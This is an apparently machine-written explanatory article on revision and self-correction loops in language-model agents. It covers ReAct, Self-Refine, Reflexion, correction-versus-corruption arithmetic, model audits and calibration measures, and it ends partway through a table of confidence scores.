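# Self-monitoring and revision in language-model agents: when feedback loops improve actions and when they fail

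## What a monitoring and revision loop is

A language-model agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as searching the web, running code or filling in a form. This software, called the harness, writes the model's prompts, passes its requests to tools and determines when the task ends. The simplest kind of agent, a single-pass agent, works through a task once and returns the result. Many agents now use a revision loop, in which they check a draft or plan, take in some information about how good it is, and then keep it, change it or start again. Revision can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so it is important to know when a loop improves on a single pass.

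Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on Friday. A single-pass agent searches a fare site, finds a flight for €92, enters the passenger's details and reports the trip as booked. It uses tools but never checks its work. The fare page was out of date and the flight was full, so the user is only on a waiting list.

When the same job runs as a loop, the agent drafts the same plan, but before any payment the harness calls the model again with the plan and the user's request, and prompts it to find what is missing. The model finds that no step checks for seats. The agent queries the airline, gets back a count of zero, switches to a €118 flight, checks that one too, and pays. Rereading the plan exposed the missing check, but the seat count had to come from the airline. Much of the research on these loops concerns this difference between rereading a plan and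 getting new information.

### Object level and meta level

The terms "monitoring" and "control" come from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which keeps a running model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is how the meta level changes what the object level does, by starting, continuing or ending an action. They compared this to a telephone handset, where listening is monitoring and speaking is control. Control gives the meta level no information about the object level, so monitoring has to supply it.

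They also described systems with only one of the two flows. A system with control but no monitoring acts without feedback. They compared a system with monitoring but no control to a spy, who has information but can't affect anything. Both are easy to build by accident with a language model. An agent told to "improve your answer" three times, whatever state the answer is in, has control without monitoring. An agent that attaches a confidence of 40% to a booking and pays anyway has monitoring without control, because the estimate doesn't affect whether it pays.

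A student preparing for an exam goes through the full cycle. She sets a standard of mastery, studies an item, judges how well she knows it, and moves on once her judgement reaches the standard. The judgement is the weak point, as an experiment described by the psychologists Nelson and Narens shows. People were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get everything right on a later test, yet they recalled 49%. Control worked as designed, since people stopped when they judged themselves ready, but their monitoring was badly off. Nelson and Narens treat such self-reports as readings from an imperfect instrument with measurable distortions, and insist that the readings matter even when they are wrong, because people act on them.

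Psychologists call this arrangement metacognition. In the functional sense used here, a system has metacognition to the extent that it forms estimates about its own work and those estimates change what it does next. This definition does not require awareness or conscious experience.

Papers on language models use the word much more freely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found no agreed definition. Many authors apply the term to any reflection followed by a rewrite. Others use it for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true, or for its capacity to change strategy when the task changes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) provides three good tests for each finding: what exactly the system monitors, how we know, and whether the result controls any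 later step. A calibrated confidence score fails the third test if nothing acts on it.

### The loop, written out

Stripped of detail, nearly every design looks like this:

```
draft = produce(task)
repeat up to N times:
    feedback = collect(task, draft)         # a critique, a test result, a tool's reply
    estimate = assess(draft, feedback)      # is this right, and how sure?
    if decide(estimate) is "stop": leave the loop
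    draft = revise(task, draft, feedback)   # edit the draft, or start again
return draft
```

Monitoring is the "assess" line. It produces a monitoring signal, which is any estimate of whether the current work is right. Feedback is the information used to make that estimate and the next version. Revision produces the next version. Control covers whether to stop or continue, whether to edit or restart, and the cap of N rounds. Real systems often merge these parts. For example, one prompt may return both the critique and the verdict on whether to stop. Like many real loops, the sketch returns the latest draft instead of the best one, so if a revision spoils a right answer, the user gets the spoiled version unless a later round repairs it.

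It is unclear whether the model or the harness does the reflecting, and Van Duijn and colleagues leave the question open. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must paste the task, the draft and the critique into each new prompt. The "meta level" is often the same model as the "object level", called with different instructions, and it reads the draft as text, much as an outsider would. Van Duijn and colleagues also note that some of the loop has since moved inside the model, as in DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length and re-examines its approach within a single output without being prompted by an outside program.

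### Three early designs

ReAct came first. Models could already write out their reasoning before answering, known as chain of thought, but they did so without any contact with the outside world, so an invented fact near the start could carry through to the end. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had the model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. Formally, they enlarged the agent's set of actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *A*, such as a Wikipedia search, returns an observation. A thought from *L* returns nothing and is added to the text that the model reads at the next step. All of ReAct's feedback therefore comes from the environment, and the model can revise its plan in its thoughts, for example by settling on soy sauce after finding no salt in the kitchen. ReAct scored 60.9% on a fact-checking benchmark,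 against 56.3% for chain of thought, but 27.4% against 29.4% on questions that combine several Wikipedia articles. One frequent failure was repeating the same thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed ReAct's performance on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, rather than to the interleaving of thought and action.

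*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023) added an explicit review step. It used one model with separate prompts for writing, criticising and rewriting. The cycle ran for at most four rounds, and each rewriting prompt included all the earlier drafts and critiques so that the model could avoid repeating a mistake. The prompts also contained examples that encouraged the model to identify the faulty passage and propose a concrete change. For a function that added up the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop, the model criticised the loop as slow and suggested the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2. The only feedback was the model's own criticism, with no test, tool or person involved.

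*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which appeared the same month, carried lessons from one attempt into the next. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If it fails, another model call reads the record and writes a note on what to do differently. The harness keeps only the last one to three notes and includes them in the prompt for the next attempt. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. The feedback differed by task. In ALFWorld it came from either a model's judgement or a simple rule, which stopped the attempt when the same action had drawn the same response more than three times or the agent had taken over 30 actions. For question answering, the evaluator compared the answer with the correct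 one, and for programming it ran a few tests that the model had written.

According to the note from the mug task, the agent had searched in the wrong order and should find the lamp first, then the mug. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug first anyway, and switched on the lamp. The note also mentioned the lamp's location, which seems to have helped more than the diagnosis. A written lesson can therefore be useful even if it doesn't correctly explain what went wrong.

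### What the first results showed

Self-Refine's gains depended heavily on the kind of task. These are the scores for GPT-4, in per cent:

| Task | Measure | Single pass | With Self-Refine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue replies | preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a sentence | coverage | 15.0 | 45.0 |
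| Speeding up code | programs optimised | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Maths problems | problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

These rows are hard to compare directly because they use different measures. The preference scores come from human raters, or GPT-4 in their place, choosing between two versions. The dialogue figures add up to 100, like shares of a vote, so they mean that the revised reply won about three-quarters of the comparisons, not that the share of correct replies tripled. The difference in measures can't fully explain why some gains were larger, though, because the gain was also large on the task of including a list of concepts, where a missing item is easy to spot.

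GPT-3.5 solved 64.1% of the maths problems both before and after revision, so GPT-4's flat result can't be explained only by its having little left to gain. Madaan and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the models' failure to detect their errors. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although the model had solved only 74.8% of the problems on its first attempt. Even if every right answer received that verdict, at least about three in four of the wrong ones must have received it too. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points. The researchers also read 35 failed revisions of code and maths and attributed 94% of them to bad feedback, which either misplaced the error or proposed an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the model carried out a good suggestion incorrectly.

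Van Duijn and colleagues ask why a model that can produce the better answer didn't do so the first time. This objection has a decent answer for the list of concepts, because it is easy to drop one of thirty items while composing a sentence and easy to see afterwards which one is missing. The objection is serious when the check is as hard as the original problem, as it may be for a subtly wrong line of algebra.

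Reflexion's results support the same conclusion. The method raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. Shinn and colleagues traced the drop to the tests the model had written. Programs that passed those tests were wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The loop ended when a program passed, so the bugs in these programs remained.

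The Reflexion paper also tested the loop with parts removed, on 50 hard Rust programming problems. The baseline solved 60% and the full loop solved 68%. With tests but no written lessons, the score stayed at 60%. With written lessons but no tests, it fell to 52%. Eight points is only four programs, so these results are only suggestive. Removing the tests took away both the information about what was broken and the signal to stop, so the agent kept editing programs that already worked.

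### New information and fresh starts

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without new outside information about it. Self-Refine is the standard example. External feedback comes from outside the model that did the work, such as a test result, a tool's output, a correction from the user or a review by another model. ReAct's observations are external feedback. The early evidence favours external feedback wherever errors are hard to see by rereading. Intrinsic self-correction still has problems in newer models. When Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one round of Self-Refine on such models in *Beyond Output Critique*, it made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right on several tasks.

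Reflexion's feedback on programming tasks comes partly from outside the model and partly from the model itself. The computer runs the program against tests, so a crash is new information. But the model writes those tests and decides what the correct output should be, so a misunderstanding of the problem can end up in both the program and the tests. In question answering, the feedback was entirely reliable because it came from an answer key, which an agent in ordinary use doesn't have. The lessons the agent wrote after its failures helped more than extra tries alone, since the baseline agents also retried their failures and solved none of them. But the gain of roughly 20 points was measured on agents that were always told when they were wrong.

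A separate choice is whether to revise within the task or make a fresh attempt. Either option works with either source of feedback, so an agent can restart because of its own criticism or change a single line because a test failed. Self-Refine edits the existing draft, which preserves whatever was already right but may also preserve a bad approach. Reflexion uses both options. On programming tasks, the model gets its previous program back with the test results and the note, and has to change that program. In ALFWorld, the harness resets the household and the agent starts over with its notes in the prompt, which lets it abandon a failed plan if the notes are useful. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the notes did not help, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds without improvement.

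A fresh attempt also requires an environment that can be reset. Resetting ALFWorld puts the mug back on the desk, but a booking agent can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket, so it has to check for seats before it pays.

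## When a second pass gains more than it loses

Self-Refine left GPT-3.5's maths score unchanged at 64.1%. The revisions may not have changed whether any answer was right, or they may have spoiled as many answers as they repaired. The difference matters because in the second case a better loop could keep the repairs and avoid the damage. The total score is consistent with both explanations, so to tell which happened, researchers have to record whether each task's answer was right before and after revision.

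### The accuracy identity

Let *p*₀ be the baseline accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right before revision. The correction rate *c* is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. The corruption rate *γ* (gamma) is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. Wrong answers make up 1 − *p*₀ of all tasks, so repairs add (1 − *p*₀)*c* to accuracy. Right answers make up *p*₀, so the damage subtracts *p*₀*γ*. An answer that stays right or stays wrong has no effect on the score, which leaves

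```
change in accuracy = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ
```

If revision repairs 40% of wrong answers (*c* = 0.40) and spoils 5% of right ones (*γ* = 0.05), its effect depends on baseline accuracy. Out of 100 tasks with a baseline of 60%, it repairs 16 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 3 of the 60 right ones, so accuracy rises 13 points. With a baseline of 90%, it repairs 4 of the 10 wrong answers and spoils 4.5 of the 90 right ones on average, so accuracy falls by half a point.

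Revision breaks even when *c*/*γ* = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀). The right-hand side is the ratio of right to wrong answers before revision, which rises from 1.5 at a baseline accuracy of 60% to 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

| Baseline | Repaired per 100 tasks | Spoiled per 100 tasks | Change (points) | Break-even corruption rate if *c* = 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 16 | 3 | +13 | 26.7% |
| 75% | 10 | 3.75 | +6.25 | 13.3% |
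| 90% | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 2 | 4.75 | −2.75 | 2.1% |

A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers it could spoil, so it needs a lower corruption rate to benefit from a second pass. A model with 95% accuracy on the first pass would do worse after revision if it spoiled more than one in 19 of its right answers, even if it fixed every error.

Stronger models may also repair a smaller share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared models on 500 hard maths problems each. GPT-3.5 got 66% right at first and then repaired 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model got 94% right and repaired 16.7%. The paper hypothesizes that strong models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes. By the break-even rule, a second pass stops helping GPT-3.5 when the corruption rate reaches 13.8%, and stops helping DeepSeek at only 1.1%. DeepSeek's correction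 rate is rough because it is based on about 30 errors, but the gap between 13.8% and 1.1% comes mostly from the models' different initial accuracy.

The identity follows from counting, so it holds for any set of tasks scored pass or fail. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, and Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, derived it independently. Reitich turned it into an audit, which must use the same tasks before and after revision and score both answers by the same rule. The audit must also specify the revision step exactly, because the two rates describe that step on those tasks, not the model in general.

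### What the labels gave away

The best-known evidence that revision can make answers worse comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 answered 200 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, then reviewed its answers without outside information. One round of review reduced the number of correct answers from 191 to 183.

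Reitich used those totals to work out the possible range of GPT-4's correction and corruption rates. GPT-4 had 191 right answers and nine wrong ones at first, so the review could spoil far more answers than it could repair. It repaired between zero and nine of the wrong answers, a correction rate of anything from zero to 100%. Since the score fell by eight, it spoiled between 8 and 17 of the right answers, a corruption rate of 4.2% to 8.9%.

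Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4 revised only the nine answers known to be wrong, and the score rose to 195. Right answers were never revised, so the corruption rate was zero by design and the gain came from exactly four repairs. An agent in ordinary use has to work out for itself which answers need revision. If GPT-4 made the same four repairs without the labels, it also spoiled 12 right answers.

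Labels don't help much when few answers are wrong. When Madaan and colleagues used labels to choose which maths answers GPT-4 should refine, its score rose by only 0.7 points from a baseline of 92.9%, so revision repaired about one error in ten.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work that showed successful self-correction on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model alone. It noted exceptions, such as tasks whose answers break into parts that a model can check separately.

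### Repeated rounds

Many agents revise more than once. If both rates stay the same from round to round, the accuracy *p*(*t*) after round *t* determines the next one:

```
p(t+1) = p(t)(1 − γ) + (1 − p(t))c
```

The first term counts right answers that survive the round, and the second counts wrong answers that the round repairs. With *c* = 0.40 and *γ* = 0.05, accuracy rises from 60% to 73% after one round, 80.2% after two and 84.1% after three. It levels off at *c*/(*c* + *γ*), here 88.9%, where repairs and damage cancel out. A single round breaks even at that same baseline, so a model that starts at 90% drifts down towards 88.9%.

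Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that level by 1 − *c* − *γ*, or 0.55 in this example. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave an equivalent formula to explain why accuracy tends to rise quickly and then flatten. Individual answers can keep changing after the score flattens. At 88.9%, each further round would make about four answers in 100 wrong and correct about four others, so the answer a user gets depends partly on when the loop stops.

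Liu and Meng used the same model, a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance that the next answer is right depends only on whether the current one is right. They tested seven language models on GSM8K, on the harder maths benchmark MATH and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. They report that a corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that didn't. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 was among the models that got worse.

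The 0.5% boundary makes sense for strong models on fairly easy benchmarks. With a baseline accuracy of 95% and a correction rate of 10%, the break-even corruption rate is 0.53%. The boundary should not be treated as a general limit, since a model with a low baseline can improve through revision even if it changes a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones.

Constant rates are a strong assumption. The model probably fixes easy errors first, which leaves harder ones for later rounds and should lower the correction rate. The model may also see its earlier drafts in the prompt, so they can affect the next revision even when the current answer is the same.

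Reitich tested part of this by chaining two revision steps. Mistral, an open-weight model, first solved arithmetic problems and pairs of linear equations. It then solved them again with a worked solution by another model, Llama 3.2, in its prompt. Finally, a third model, Qwen 2.5, checked each answer and replaced any it judged wrong. If the chance that the final answer is correct depends only on whether Mistral's second answer was correct, multiplying the transition rates of the two steps should give the rates for the whole chain.

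Within each batch of 600 problems, the product came close on average, although one predicted probability was off by 13 points in one group of problems. Forecasts for a new batch were worse when they used a single set of rates for every kind of problem, overestimating final accuracy by about 12 points on the linear equations and 11 points on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each kind of problem cut those errors to about 2 and 6 points, so much of the error came from averaging over easy and hard problems. But the chain had only two steps, carried out by different models, so it doesn't show whether one model's rates stay constant when it revises the same answer repeatedly.

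Scores from *RefineBench* (2025), which grades answers against checklists, give more direct evidence on that. Under constant rates, every change in accuracy should be smaller than the one before. GPT-4o-mini's checklist accuracy instead fell from 39.6% to 38.4%, 37.4%, 35.4% and 33.6%, so the last two losses were larger than the first two. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate, a stricter measure, rose from 18.7% to 20.8% after one revision and then stayed at 20.8% for three more. The formula can only produce such an abrupt stop if *c* + *γ* = 1, which would mean that the revised answer did not depend on the previous one. The model more likely stopped making changes that affected its score.

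The repeated-round model still explains well why gains shrink, but I wouldn't trust it to predict the fifth round's gain from the first round's.

 *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) avoids the assumption by counting repairs and losses separately in every round.

### Gains and losses in 29 open models

The largest set of paired counts comes from Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a September audit of 29 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered a question, reread the question alongside its answer, and answered again without new information. Zhang used GSM8K and two yes-or-no benchmarks: BoolQ, which asks about a short passage, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations.

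Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Many of these losses were tiny. On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 were smaller than one point, too small to mean much for any single model. The transition counts are more informative:

| Model and benchmark | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even corruption rate | Change (points) |
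| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | none | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 301 of 750 (40.1%) | 50 of 1,496 (3.3%) | 20.1% | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | 12.4% | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 96 of 463 (20.7%) | 40 of 2,807 (1.4%) | 3.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | 4.2% | −1.1 |

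Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B repaired the same share of their errors. The 8B model spoiled a far larger share of its right answers but had a much better overall result, because it started with only 230 right answers and would have gained even if revision had spoiled them all. The 70B model needed a corruption rate below 4.2% to gain, and its actual rate was a little over one percentage point above that. Its 122 repairs were still worth having, and Zhang tested gates meant to keep such repairs and block the damage, with mixed results.

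Zhang's audit leaves out commercial frontier models, and none of its benchmarks makes a wrong answer easy to spot. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks where a second look might help. One was SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires working through the formula.

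All five models improved on SAT. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from 97% to 100%. Even a model with a high baseline can improve when its corruption rate is zero. On harder reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the same models changed correct answers to wrong ones on up to 13.25% of all questions, compared with at most 2.1% on SAT.

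Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy it is to check an answer in each part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The average gain from revision tended to be larger where answers were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). The ratings are model judgements, but the correlation is consistent with the SAT result.

Revision did harm in one of the word games, Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The model was barely reviewing its clues, since it threw out good ones along with bad ones.

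### Prompts and added context

Changing only the wording of the review instruction can change both rates. Zhang gave 11 models the same initial BoolQ answers with five instructions for reviewing them. A neutral prompt asked for a quick double-check and told the model to keep its answer unless the passage contradicted it. Two others pushed harder for keeping the answer, and two pushed for switching. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral prompt. Stronger pressure to switch increased repairs, but it increased damage more. Zhang gives no uncertainty intervals for these averages, so small differences between prompts could be noise.

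A better prompt can sometimes remove most of the damage. When Liu and Meng had GPT-4o-mini verify its answer first, its corruption rate dropped from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate can't produce a six-point loss in one round, so the original loss presumably built up over several. The new prompt stopped the losses but produced little gain, as one would expect if it made the model more cautious but no better at maths.

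Extra material in the prompt can have the opposite effect. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 Python programs that it had written and that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When material from Mistral was added to the prompt, with everything else unchanged, it broke 100, including 83 that it had not broken without the added material.

All 357 programs worked at the start, so this experiment measures only how often revision breaks working programs. They came from a set of 960 tasks, and the programs for the other 603 failed. To break even over the whole set, revision would have to repair 100 of those 603 (about 17%) with the added material, or 28 (about 5%) without it. Revision with the added material might repair that many, but this experiment didn't measure repairs.

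Seeing another model's worked solution can help or hurt, depending on which model is the stronger solver. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 initially scored 83.8% and Mistral 34.6%. Mistral's solutions often led Llama into error. Llama corrected 32 wrong answers after seeing them but spoiled 114 right ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 answers and spoiled 10, raising its accuracy to 85.2%.

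When Qwen 2.5 had to pick the best of four candidate answers, part of its apparent good judgement about when to keep the original answer was a preference for the first option listed. Reitich found that it kept the original 79% of the time when that answer was listed first, but only 28% of the time after he shuffled the list. It still favoured whichever answer came first. With shuffling, the estimated correction rate rose from 25.5% to 34.9%, and the corruption rate rose from 1.7% to 8.4%.

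### Format repair

Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 25.5 points is among the largest in Zhang's audit, but the model's baseline of 17.4% is suspiciously low. Reitich measured 71.8% for Llama 3.2, a model from the same family, on 1,319 GSM8K problems. In Zhang's results, Llama-3.1-70B starts at 35.5%, Llama-3.3-70B at 71.8% and Qwen2.5-72B at 40.9%. It is hard to believe that models this large fail most grade-school maths problems when GPT-3.5 could solve about two-thirds of them in 2023.

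The more likely problem is how the experiment obtained or read the first answers. At least one of Zhang's GSM8K runs stopped each response after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which cuts off a longer worked solution before it reaches the answer. If the scoring program then picks up a number from the middle of the calculation, the response counts as an ordinary wrong answer. The review prompt for maths asks for a single short line, which fits easily within the limit. Zhang didn't test this explanation for Llama-3.1-8B, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the model's 381 "repairs" could include many problems that it had been about to solve the first time.

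*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) measured how much this kind of format repair can distort results. In its analysis, the total change in accuracy has three parts. The content effect is the change on tasks where the scoring program could read both the original and revised answers. Format recovery is the gain on tasks where it could read only the revised answer, and format loss is the drop on tasks where it could read only the original.

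In one comparison, Qwen3.5-4B appeared to lose 6.8 points on GSM8K when it revised its answers. After the researchers rewrote the prompts and allowed longer responses, it appeared to gain 1.0 point. The change due to the content of the answers was −0.3 points both times. Almost all of the apparent loss, and all of the apparent gain, came from changes in how often the program could find an answer.

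Asking for the missing answer was often enough. For GSM8K responses from Qwen3.5-4B that had no readable answer, the researchers added the words "Therefore, my final answer is" and let the model finish the sentence. This recovered the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the full revision procedure.

Chen and colleagues then kept the models' existing reasoning and forced the models to end with a valid option letter or number. Among settings with a substantial format problem, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the content effect. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the apparent gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3, while the content effect was 0.8. The remaining gain might reflect real corrections to answers that were unreadable at first. It might also come from the forced ending, which gives the model one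 more chance to answer.

Format doesn't explain all the effects of a second pass. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed readable answers, and these changes did net harm in five of six settings. Larger models made small but real gains on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Chen and colleagues also tried two much larger models and found no effect on content, despite apparent gains of up to 27.5 points. That result is weak evidence, because most of those runs had too many unreadable answers to meet the study's quality threshold.

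Scoring problems can also exaggerate harm or hide what happened. In Zhang's audit, Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. That is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that many revised answers were unreadable, though a habit of switching whenever asked to review could also contribute. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, with no answers corrected or spoiled. The model replied "keep" in 869 cases, and the software kept the original answer by default in another 432, so the unchanged score is little evidence of how well the model can revise.

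### Multiple-choice and open answers

The form of the answer also affects how often a model changes it. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions twice, once as multiple choice and once requiring a written answer, and had them review their answers for up to five rounds. One set of questions asked what an ambiguous pronoun referred to, and the other targeted common misconceptions.

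Written answers changed often. Early rounds corrected many of them, but later rounds eventually made more answers wrong than right. Multiple-choice answers changed much less, so both right and wrong ones usually stayed the same. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that when a model initially gives the correct option a low probability, that probability rarely rises enough for the model to choose it later.

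Some of the pattern in written answers would appear even if the model repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones at constant rates, because as accuracy rises, there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. But at constant rates, a model that starts below the accuracy at which it levels off would never spoil more answers than it repaired. The results of Rahmani and colleagues therefore suggest that the rates get worse over time. However, they matched multiple-choice answers against the correct option, while a language model graded the written ones. If that grader scored two wordings of the same answer differently, some of the recorded changes would not be real.

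Newer models don't always keep their right answers to multiple-choice questions when they revise. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones and lost half a point overall. On the part without answer options, it changed 24% of its right answers to wrong ones but gained 3.2 points overall. Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.1 also had better results from revision without options, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had slightly better results with them. The two parts contain different tasks, so the answer format may not be the cause of these differences.

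Multiple choice also makes it easier to get a right answer by luck. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11% at first and 13.5% after revision, a gain that was not statistically significant. Only 2.5% of its answers were right both times. Revision made more than three-quarters of the initially right answers wrong and a slightly larger number of wrong answers right, which looks much more like guessing again than checking.

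## Whether a model can tell that its own work is wrong

An accurate model gains from intrinsic self-correction only if it changes its wrong answers far more readily than its right ones, so it must be able to tell them apart to some degree. Doing so involves four abilities, and a model can have one without another. Before starting, the agent that booked a full flight from Lisbon to Oslo could have predicted how likely it was to end up with a confirmed seat. Afterwards, it could have detected that something had gone wrong, located the faulty step (paying without checking for seats) and diagnosed the cause (an out-of-date fare page). An agent that can detect the failure but not locate or diagnose it may start again and pay for the same full flight.

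*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* measured separately how well older models detect and correct their own errors. GPT-3.5 recognised that 137 of its 168 incorrect maths solutions were wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of 148. Yet when prompted to check and fix its work, Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of the 148, a slightly higher share than GPT-3.5 did. A model can evidently reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without recognising that its first answer was wrong.

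In the same experiment, the models named the faulty step and then received that location as a hint. With the hint, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%, perhaps because many hints pointed to the wrong step. The paper concludes that hints hurt every model, but in its results DeepSeek improved from 5 corrections out of 30 to 8.

The detection rates cover only wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%, so GPT-3.5's 82% could reflect good judgement or a tendency to call solutions wrong. A fair test must also include the model's ratings of its correct solutions.

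### Discrimination and calibration

One measure of a confidence score's quality is discrimination, or how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

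Calibration is how well the numbers match reality. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bands by stated confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps:

```
ECE = sum over bands of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|
```

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. An ECE of zero means confidence matches accuracy in every band.

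Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four right. It states 99%, 98%, 97% and 96% confidence in the right answers, and 95%, 94%, 93%, 92%, 91% and 90% in the wrong ones. It states higher confidence in every right answer than in any wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. But its average confidence is 94.5% and its accuracy is 40%, so its ECE is 0.545 when all ten answers are grouped in one band from 90% to 100%.

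A harness that revises anything below 80% confidence would leave all six errors in place. Raising the threshold to 95.5% would catch all six and leave the four right answers alone. This kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to fix if marked answers are available for choosing the threshold. Poor discrimination is much harder to fix. A model that stated 40% confidence in all ten answers would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, and no threshold could separate its errors from its right answers.

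### Confidence before and after solving

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 reasoning problems involving text, code and images. Each model was told not to start solving a problem until it had rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly it felt that it knew the answer. It then solved the problem and rated its confidence in the result.

| Model | AUROC before solving | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
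| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at least 0.60 | 0.745 | 0.132 | 0.112 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 | 0.158 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.165 | 0.298 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.495 | 0.408 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 | 0.369 | 0.455 |
| Trinity | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.584 | 0.481 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55 to 0.60 | at least 0.60 | 0.541 | 0.490 |
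| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.466 | 0.518 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.465 | 0.528 |

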